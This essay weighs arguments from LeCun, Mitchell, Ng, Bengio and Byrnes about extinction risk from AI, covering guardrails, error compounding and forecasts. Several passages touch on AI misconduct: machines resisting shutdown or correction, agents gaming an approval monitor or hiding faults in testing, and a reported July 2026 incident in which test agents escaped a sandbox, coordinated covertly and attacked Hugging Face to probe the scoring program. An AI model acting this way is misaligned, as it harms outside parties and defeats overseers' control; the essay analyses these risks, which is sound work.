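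Planning is slow, so LeCun also gives the machine a faster mode, which he compares to the quick, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. In this mode a trained network chooses an action directly from the current situation, without using the world model or the cost module. It learns by imitating the plans that the slow mode has found. The machine could therefore act without checking its guardrails. In an unfamiliar situation its safety would depend on its training, and LeCun criticizes LLMs for the same dependence. Engineers could require the slow mode for anything risky, but the machine would then have to recognize the risk before making a plan.

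LeCun said in 2019 that engineers could add safeguard terms later, which is also hard to reconcile with his 2022 claim that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to external modifications, or the machine's behaviour might collapse or drift. There is a good case for both positions, since guardrails offer little protection if the machine can rewrite them, but engineers need some way to correct their first mistakes. LeCun could reconcile the two by letting engineers change the terms between versions while preventing the machine from changing them itself. But the machine might resist the engineers' changes, as it might resist shutdown, unless one of its costs rewarded accepting them.

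### What to put in the cost module

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a critique of LeCun's paper in 2023. He agreed that the design might lead to controllable and even kind machines, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost, which is roughly the equivalent of innate drives in humans. This is a hard technical problem that remains unsolved. Byrnes expects that LeCun's approach, as it stands, would produce human-level AIs that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for humanity.

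LeCun's examples show why this is difficult. To give a robot something like empathy, he suggests lowering the value of its cost function when it perceives joy in nearby humans. The robot would then have a reason to be around people who look happy. It could achieve this by helping people, but also by drugging them or seeking out those who smile easily. He also suggests making human pain unpleasant to the robot. The robot could respond by relieving the pain or by leaving the room.

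LeCun prefers objectives to programmed behaviour because a machine with an objective can adapt when conditions change, while a fixed routine would fail. The same flexibility would help the machine get around a badly written guardrail.

The paper also complicates his argument from evolution, because it proposes giving robots built-in equivalents of pain, hunger and instinctive fear, which would respond to damage, low power and other conditions. It also mentions a possible drive to take actions with an observable impact on the world. A strong enough penalty for low power, deliberately built in by engineers, could give a robot a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though a low-battery warning is hardly a desire to dominate.

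Hinton also wants to build in a drive. In August 2025 he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. He wanted to hardwire two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler ones, such as a rule against running people over. The two therefore favour similar solutions, although Hinton is much less confident that anyone will find one in time. Maternal care evolved, so such a drive is possible, but engineers have no cost function for it that they can copy.

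LeCun could answer Byrnes as he answered Russell, by saying engineers can correct the objective as problems appear. That answer is convincing for a warehouse robot, which can keep away from people without any theory of human values. Engineers can list most of the ways it might hurt someone and test for the rest. The answer is less convincing for a machine that can devise strategies its engineers haven't thought of. LeCun's own list of what the proposal lacked included training from video, the search for good actions, the memory and the configurator, but not the choice of intrinsic costs. He seems to have regarded that choice as ordinary engineering, whereas Byrnes thinks it is the part nobody knows how to do.

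### Leaving the goals out

Bengio proposes building an AI without goals of its own. He told Fortune (2026) in January that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" about where AI was heading and had no idea how to fix it. His work at LawZero, he said, had since made him very confident that people could build AI systems with no hidden goals or agendas. His design, which he calls Scientist AI, is meant to explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without taking actions to bring anything about. If someone asked whether a plan would hurt anyone, it would answer with a probability, regardless of which plan its users preferred.

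Bengio's Scientist AI keeps the world model of LeCun's machine but removes the actor and the task cost. It would have no reason to disable an off switch, because staying on would not help it achieve anything. Bengio also wants to use it to supervise agents, blocking any action they propose if the estimated chance of harm is too high. That is close to LeCun's guardrail, except that a separate system with no task of its own makes the prediction.

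Scientist AI still needs an accurate world model and a definition of harm, so the separation doesn't help the woman behind the crate if Scientist AI misses her too. The search problem also returns if an agent can keep submitting plans until one is approved. With a 1% error rate, 100 dangerous proposals again give a 63% chance of at least one bad approval. Limiting the number of attempts would help, but not if the agent learned which kinds of plan Scientist AI tended to misjudge.

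Bengio also faces a difficulty that LeCun avoids. People want AI that does things, and a good predictor may be easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and ask again. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor had none. LeCun's machine is useful as an agent from the start, although a careless company could leave out the guardrails.

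LeCun expects people to stay in charge of such agents, just as leaders stay in charge of cleverer advisers. "We will still be their boss", he told Manyika, and he compared the relationship to that between a PhD supervisor and a student, except that the student is meant to become independent eventually. The comparison describes well what LeCun wants, but it isn't evidence that engineers can build it. A student usually cares about the degree and the supervisor's opinion, whereas an AI would follow instructions only if its cost functions made it do so.

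By 2026 Bengio agreed with LeCun that safe and very capable AI is possible in principle. His warning in September that humanity is "losing control" is consistent with this, because companies can keep building unsafe systems even if safer ones are possible.

### The turbojet argument

LeCun has little patience with objections to machines that don't exist yet. In 2023 he compared them to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers made jet engines extremely reliable by building them, finding out what went wrong and improving them, not by theory alone. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* defends him with the same argument, adding the examples of cars and nuclear power. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun brushed aside security fears at the VivaTech trade fair by noting that email had brought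 spam and scams and that people had fixed those too.

The date in the analogy weakens it, since Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. Someone could have used his drawings to ask how the engine might fail. LeCun has been in a similar position since he published his design in 2022. He can't be expected to foresee every fault, but critics like Byrnes can reasonably ask about those visible in the design.

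Refinement also depends on people being able to correct the design after a failure. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner in commercial service, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing everyone on board. The authorities grounded the fleet, engineers tested other Comets, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. If an AI permanently took control from people, nobody could investigate the failure and release a better version. The grounding is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's opposition to slowing AI down.

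LeCun's best reply is that progress will be gradual, as he argued in Seoul, so early failures should be small enough to learn from. If later systems make the same kinds of mistakes as early ones, engineers could correct them before the machines become powerful. We can't infer from aviation whether AI will follow this pattern, because a more capable AI might fail in a new way or deliberately hide its faults during testing, as no jet engine can.

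LeCun also said in 2023 that if people realize a system isn't safe, they won't build it. This requires them to discover the danger beforehand and hold back even if a competitor doesn't.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 gives some idea of how this works in practice. It took place during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

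LeCun told Forlini that incidents like this were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The findings support much of this. A properly sealed sandbox would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. METR's account of the agents' motives also doesn't include a desire to rule over people.

But his statement that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked is true only in a narrow sense. OpenAI had set them a test but hadn't asked them to attack an outside company. As in Russell's coffee example, they took a harmful step that seemed useful for the task. The sandbox's failure explains how the agents got out, but not why about 700 of them joined in once they could.

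The incident also didn't test objective-driven AI, because OpenAI's agents didn't use LeCun's design. He could cite the attack as a reason to replace LLM agents with that design. A guardrail against breaking into other people's computers might have stopped the agents if it could distinguish a real company's servers from the targets in a hacking exercise. An agent could get this wrong if its world model misidentified the servers or if the engineers had defined the forbidden targets badly.

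The attack does count against the idea that people won't build unsafe systems, because OpenAI built these agents and ran them in an environment that failed to contain them. In 2019 LeCun trusted engineers not to be stupid enough to build such systems, but he now complains that many of the laboratories building the most advanced AI don't understand how to secure it. Even if he is right that competent engineers could prevent a disaster, his complaint makes it harder to trust that they will be in charge.

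Other people have drawn that conclusion from the same weakness. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher named poor understanding of cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management". *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a column in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, points out that Bessent and LeCun agree on the cause, but LeCun sees no reason for fear while Bessent wants companies held responsible for the damage.

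LeCun's view of the danger from LLMs is unclear. In *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, he said he doesn't see these systems as dangerous because he doesn't consider them intelligent. Yet at Davos he had warned of disaster from LLM agents. He may mean that they can cause ordinary damage without threatening humanity, which would make the two statements consistent. The July attack nevertheless shows that agents don't need to be intelligent in his sense to cause serious trouble.

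### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun counts on better AIs to police any dangerous machine that gets loose. Byrnes objects that this plan depends on having powerful AIs that reliably do what people want, and it fails if nobody knows how to build them. The defence therefore can't make up for a failure of LeCun's design, and policing AIs built to that design may have the same faults.

LeCun can reply that a defending machine needn't be as clever as its opponent. A spam filter stops most junk mail without understanding it, and a narrow system is easier to test than one that can plan anything. Narrow defences work best against attacks that resemble earlier ones. A machine that can invent new methods may get past them, and a defender general enough to keep up would need reliable guardrails of its own.

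The defender also has to act in time. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

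## Whether dangerous AI is near enough to reason about

Guardrails matter less if AI is not yet dangerous. LeCun, Mitchell and Ng all think the extinction warnings come too early, but for different reasons. LeCun says that LLMs will never reach human level. Mitchell says that scientists understand intelligence too poorly to forecast machines that could threaten humanity. Ng has long thought it pointless to work on so distant a danger. A breakthrough could prove LeCun wrong without refuting Mitchell's argument, and if Ng were wrong about the timing, he could still ask how exactly a machine would kill everyone.

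### What LLMs are missing

LeCun expects AI to reach human level eventually and disagrees only about how it will get there. He thinks the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs (LeCun and Manyika), while much of the industry believes it already has the right method and only needs to scale it up.

Of the missing parts, LeCun stresses a world model most. An LLM can predict text because the number of possible next words is finite, so it can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun concludes that a machine trained on words learns how people describe the world but not how the world behaves.

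On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it, which makes the object move too. He believed that no text explains this, because everybody knows it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within little more than a year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. This doesn't refute his general point, since a model might know that the object moves with the table and still be unable to predict how a tray of full glasses will slide. But text evidently contains more physics than LeCun thought, and his judgments about what LLMs can never learn aren't reliable. For years he had championed training networks to predict hidden parts of their data, but he told Manyika he hadn't expected the main success to come in language.

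He supports the argument with a calculation, which ITHome's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At about three bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens are roughly 100 terabytes of text. A person reading for twelve hours a day would need 400,000 years to read it all, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the optic nerve, at about 2 megabytes per second, has carried about 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the LLM has from its text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

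Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. People blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so human intelligence can't depend on those 115 terabytes. LeCun also describes his 20 to 30 trillion tokens as nearly all publicly available text, but the research group Epoch AI, cited by Xataka, estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text. Epoch does expect developers to run short of new text between 2026 and 2032, which supports LeCun's case against simply adding more. But his conclusion only covers models trained on text, and the leading models now learn from images as well.

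### How errors multiply

LeCun's other argument is mathematical. An LLM builds its answer one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every step has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, the errors are independent, and the model never gets back on course. The chance that all $n$ steps are correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

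If $e$ is 0.01, the chance is about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits the argument to LeCun, among others, and notes that people have used it to predict a hard limit on what such systems can do.

The mathematics is correct, but the assumptions fit LLMs badly. To begin with, most tokens hardly matter. If a model writes "big" where "large" was the better word, nothing follows from it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* therefore separates a small number $k$ of key tokens, which hold a long answer together, from all the others:

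$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose ten tokens in 1,000 are key, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%. The chance of a correct answer is now about 90%. This only helps while key tokens stay rare. A proof twice as long may need twice as many of them, in which case the chance of success again falls exponentially with length, though far more slowly.

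Giving up independence can also make matters worse for the model. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a case in which earlier errors stay in the text and raise the risk of later ones. The failure probability at step $t$ is then

$$q_t\approx\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

where $\bar q$ is the failure rate after a clean start and $c$ measures how much each past error hurts. With a starting rate of 0.1% and $c$ at 0.01, the risk reaches about 14% at step 500. Nobody fitted these numbers to a real model, and the paper presents the formula only as an intuition. There is some evidence of such an effect, however. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) looked at multiplication, where the last digit of the answer is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The LLMs often got it wrong when they had to write out the whole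 answer, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. One explanation the paper offers is that a model which has already written a wrong digit continues in the same vein, as though the task were to produce a wrong answer.

The assumption that the model can't recover is the weakest of the three. An LLM can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was mistaken and redo it, and current models do this routinely. How well they do it is less clear. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits the skill into noticing an error, finding where it is and repairing it, and cites growing evidence that models have trouble correcting themselves without outside help. It also proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to fix. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) accepts much of LeCun's diagnosis and responds with a method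 that generates and corrects text one segment at a time.

An outside check can make a model much more likely to complete a long task without error. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a checker catches 99 of every 100 wrong steps, which the model then redoes. The error rate falls to about 0.01%, and the chance of getting 1,000 steps right rises from 0.004% to about 90%. A programmer's tests can provide this check for code. Nothing comparable exists for a plan to win an election or negotiate a treaty, so LeCun's formula should describe such tasks better than it describes programming.

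Defenders of LLMs sometimes answer that a chain of next-token probabilities can represent any text, including a perfect plan. That is true, but as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out, it only tells us what a network could express. The paper adds that LeCun's argument is also incomplete, because it only explains how a model might fail to carry out a plan. A model could also fail to learn to plan in the first place. Training supplies the correct beginning of each answer, so the model may learn to continue good beginnings without learning to find them.

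In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave LeCun's formula some support. He used data from METR, which estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute explained the results quite well, and this produces the same exponential decline in success. METR's estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview three years later. If each minute counts as a step, the error rate fell from about 18% to 0.07%. LeCun may be roughly right about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't impose a ceiling as long as developers can keep reducing $e$.

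The 16-hour figure is for tasks that the model fails half the time, most of them in software. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

### LeCun's forecasts and the results of 2026

LeCun has put dates on some of his predictions, and none of the deadlines has passed. At Davos in January 2025 he said that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. That March, on the Big Technology Podcast, he said that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI, and certainly not within two years. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge, but not in the next three years.

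A claim he made without giving a date has held up worse. Xataka reports that he said on the podcast that using an LLM may seem like having a PhD beside you, but that the LLM is a system with gigantic memory and retrieval that does not invent new solutions.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out the rules and how to win. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the launch scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models. Both results count against the view that these systems can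 only handle what they have seen before, although a game on a grid is much easier to predict than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, report that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had checked the proof on his own computer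 and had seen at least three other verifications.

Alpöge supplied an important idea, but it is hard to describe what Claude did as retrieval. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous claim in an easier setting. Stepanov's technique breaks down for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, said, "I don't think any human was about to find this", in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

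The usual caution about such announcements applies less here. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors and that several independent checkers accepted it, although some additional checks were still running on 22 November. This certification does not amount to recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. The proof also has no human-readable version. These gaps matter more for how much mathematicians will learn from the proof than for whether it is correct.

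The proof also shows the problem with using the compounding formula as a ceiling. If Claude had written 17 million lines unaided with one error per million, the chance of a flawless result would have been about one in 24 million. But Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and a rejected step can be tried again. LeCun could reply that this is no longer a pure LLM. He told Manyika that when the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a system can run it, check it and rate itself. That distinction is reasonable for a scientist to draw, but it is much less useful for predicting when dangerous AI will arrive, because companies can add whatever a pure LLM lacks.

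LeCun had partly allowed for such successes. In Seoul in October, he said the LLM approach does very well at tasks with predictable sequences, such as programming and mathematics, but that most of the real world is far harder to predict than language, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). After Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun answered on 22 November that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He said there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, and no robot that could come close to what an eight-year-old does without prior training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also printed replies, including that a 17-year-old learner driver has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars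 already carry paying passengers.

LeCun was already using the teenage driver test in his 2022 paper, so he didn't invent it after his old test failed. But "LLMs can't drive" is a much smaller claim than "LLMs can't invent". It still matters for extinction, because a machine that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity unless robots could run power stations and repair what broke. Clumsiness with physical objects offers less protection against a loss of human control, because a machine could pay people to do the physical work or deceive them into doing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without any physical work.

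Others expect superintelligence very soon. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, whose theorems on power-seeking appeared earlier, said in October that it could be a year to 18 months away, NDTV reported. Turner's 18 months end in April 2028, and LeCun's three years end in September 2029.

### Mitchell's objection to the forecasts

Mitchell's doubts are more fundamental than LeCun's because she proposes no alternative approach. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she describes four fallacies behind the field's failed predictions.

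- People assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Mitchell borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, that this is like taking the first monkey to climb a tree for progress towards landing on the moon.
- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and likewise with what is hard. In fact, computers beat grandmasters at chess long before any robot could clear a table. LeCun's learner driver makes the same point.
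- They use wishful names. If a researcher calls a program's routine "understand", or calls a test "reading comprehension", readers will think the program does what the name says.
- They think intelligence is all in the brain, and so could run on a computer without a body. Mitchell thinks that human reasoning depends on the body, the emotions and the culture a person grows up in, and doubts that anyone could extract a purely rational part.

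She published this in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the paper is strongest as a warning against reading too much into a single success. The Riemann proof, for example, is one of the hardest things anybody has asked of a machine, but it is little evidence of whether Claude could run a small shop. Her case for the first fallacy has lost some force, though, because the same kind of system now writes software, proves theorems and plays unfamiliar games.

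Mitchell draws on the fourth fallacy to answer the best-known stories of disaster. In 2019 Russell imagined a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell replied in the New York Times that a machine clever enough to do this would hardly misread its instructions so badly. To defeat people, it would need a broad understanding of them and their world, including what they had meant.

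Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange. In 2023 he put four propositions to Mitchell, one of which distinguishes two meanings of "common sense". It can mean knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, or holding values, such as that it is bad to murder a friend for his belongings. An intelligent sociopath knows what other people think is wrong but isn't moved by it. A machine could likewise understand Russell's instruction as its users meant it and still pursue something else. Mitchell can reply that sociopaths have bodies, emotions and childhoods, so they don't show that intelligence can exist without these. But Byrnes's argument requires only that someone can understand a moral rule without caring about it, and sociopaths do show that.

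Byrnes's claims about dates are also hard to dispute. He wrote that nobody should be 99% confident that AI is more than 30 years away from some achievement. Thirty years earlier, deep learning was an obscure field and people boasted of home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He agreed with Mitchell that LLMs were a dead end, but pointed out that other researchers were working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and whatever else she might think was missing. He added that 30 years is well within the foreseeable future. Governments plan for the climate of 2050 and beyond, and one American military programme had plans reaching into the 2080s.

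Mitchell's own principle supports him. If scientists understand intelligence too poorly to say when human-level AI will come, they also can't say that it won't come soon. The failed predictions she recounts were made by optimists, but sceptics' predictions also fared badly from 2021 to 2026.

Byrnes's last proposition concerns evidence. Mitchell has dismissed talk of AI wiping out humanity as "ungrounded speculation", and she wants claims about the future to rest on a scientific understanding of intelligence. Byrnes asked her to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer every year. No tested mathematical model could give the probability that the aliens will destroy us, yet nobody would call the probability negligible. He is right that a danger can be real without a validated model of it. But everyone in his thought experiment can see the ships, and it leaves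 open how closely AI resembles them, which is what Mitchell disputes.

More recently, she has questioned how people interpret AI's behavior. In a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, which she turned into an essay the following month, she argued that AI researchers should test their machines as carefully as psychologists test babies and animals. She described a famous experiment in which babies watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push it down. The babies preferred the helper, which seemed to show an inborn moral sense. Then other researchers noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill in the helping scenes. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom after being pushed down, babies preferred the character that had pushed it.

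Mitchell and her colleagues found something similar in AI models in 2025. They gave models simple visual puzzles from a set called ConceptARC and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the puzzles came as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts much more often than people's did. When the puzzles came as images, accuracy dropped sharply, though the models often stated a correct rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore overestimate how well a model grasps the rules in text puzzles and underestimate it in image puzzles.

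This is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark score shows general ability, including a score on ARC-AGI-3. It is a weaker reason for calm. A machine that reaches the right answer by an odd shortcut may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which makes it less able to carry out a long scheme but also harder for the people in charge of it to predict. And it could do harm, such as emptying a bank, without reasoning as we do.

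### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day overpopulate the planet, but nobody has landed there yet, so there is nothing useful to do about it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) survey such arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism* and firmly reject them. They also cite Ng's view that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to mean much, and quote a similar remark by the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared the work to trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

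Russell answered that nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars, whereas laboratories are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. His comparison has held up better than Ng's, because several of the world's richest companies now say openly that they are working on human-level AI, whereas in 2015 it was still possible to think of it as a distant prospect that no one was pursuing.

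Littman's remark is harder to dismiss, because some safety work depends on the design of the machine. A detailed plan for controlling a system that learns from video may be useless if the dangerous system turns out to work differently. But engineers can build a secure sandbox, and governments can require companies to report accidents, before anyone knows how a superintelligence will work.

Since 2023 Ng has argued less often that dangerous AI is far off and more often asked for a concrete path to extinction. He said he had looked for one and found mostly vague statements that it could happen. He wrote that he couldn't prove AI won't wipe out humanity, but he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. Byrnes uses an alien analogy too, and both men agree that an unproven danger may deserve attention. But Ng thinks AI belongs with the dangers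 anyone can make up, while Byrnes thinks people can already see this one coming.

Late in 2023 Ng tested a possible path to disaster himself. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a global nuclear war, then told it to reduce carbon emissions and said that humans were their main cause. However he worded the prompt, the model never called the function and chose options such as a publicity campaign instead. The test resembles Russell's climate story, and the model behaved as Mitchell would have predicted. But GPT-4 had been extensively trained to refuse such actions, and anyone reading the prompt could see which answer was wrong. The test shows that an obvious version of the disaster didn't happen with a model that nobody considered superintelligent.

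Ng's demand for a path is reasonable, and those who issue the warnings have often answered it poorly. One difficulty is that any detailed story needs many things to go wrong, and the probabilities multiply, as in LeCun's formula. A route with six steps, each as likely as not, has a chance of about 1.6%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote sceptics who argue that failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse. But there may be more than one route. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 1.6% chance, the chance that at least one would lead to catastrophe would be about 15%. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody knows the real number of routes or steps, and the routes would hardly be independent. Still, a critic can find every individual story improbable without having shown that the overall danger is small.

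People who worry about extinction often argue that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. That is true, but the beginner has centuries of games as evidence. Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, so the comparison assumes a strength that is still in dispute. Ng can reasonably ask for a more specific argument, such as an account of which systems an AI would have to control and why people couldn't take them back.

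More recently Ng has concentrated on countering exaggerated claims about AI. In January 2026 he proposed a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge would give either an AI or a skilled professional a computer, internet access and several days of work chosen by the judge, such as training for a call-centre job and then doing it. The AI would pass if it did the work as well as the professional. Ng meant the test to reduce hype, since companies can't prepare for tasks they haven't seen. The test could also count against his own claim that dangerous AI is far off. An AI that passed under many different judges would be able to do most work that people do at a computer, which would make it hard to keep comparing fears of AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars.

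### If the date is late

Bengio responded to these objections in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He didn't claim to know when human-level AI would come. He argued that statements such as "it only predicts the next word" or "it will never be conscious" miss the point, because the danger comes from what a machine can do. He also thought people should look at the trend in capabilities rather than at current models' mistakes. He accepted that human-level AI might be decades away, but argued that laws, treaties and safety methods also take a long time to develop, and that nobody can be sure of having those decades.

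He also rejected the charge that this is a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even a minuscule probability decisive. Bengio thinks the probabilities aren't minuscule. If someone puts the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 30%, and the chance that people then permanently lose control at 10%, the combined chance is 3%, which is above the 1% that Bengio has called unacceptable. To get below 1% by disputing only the timing, a dissenter would have to put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years under 10%. Mitchell might defend such a figure, but she would need much of the confidence about the future that she criticizes in others.

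LeCun can't dismiss dangerous AI as too remote to reason about, since he is trying to build human-level AI. In Paris he said that only an AI superior to humans could bring about the dangers described by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and that such an AI would probably emerge. His three-year forecast is therefore about when the danger could begin, and it doesn't cover 2030 or 2040. Beyond those three years, he has to rely entirely on his claim that engineers can keep the machines obedient.

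The limits of LLMs can't reassure anyone for long if AMI Labs is working to overcome them. A machine that could predict the physical world and plan in it would not have the limitation LeCun cites when he mocks today's superintelligence. Alliancy ended its account of his lecture by observing that the world models he wants to create seem to be the ones people should worry about.

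## Whether the warnings themselves do harm, and whose interests they serve

Some critics object more to the effects of the extinction warnings than to their claims. They say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, and that it leads to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. These complaints would not make AI any safer if they were correct, but they matter for how strongly people should press the warnings and how much anyone should trust the warnings that come from companies.

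### Attention to present harms

Mitchell and many other critics think that warnings of extinction distract people from present problems such as biased software and disinformation. The complaint is older than the warnings of 2023. Some of the experts interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might have this effect. One said that such stories are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

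In the summer of 2023, an editorial in the journal Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a week later the Washington Post quoted critics who accused people worried about such a doomsday of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and neglecting many others. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, was among those who named copyright theft and lost jobs as the neglected problems. LeCun mentioned the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

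The complaint could mean that people worry less about AI's present harms after hearing about extinction, which an experiment can test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments that they ran between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, each of whom took part in only one. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

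Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, the headlines were all about catastrophic risks, all about immediate harms, or all about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be.

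The catastrophic headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and researchers usually take an effect seriously if its p-value is below 0.05.

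| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur, 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

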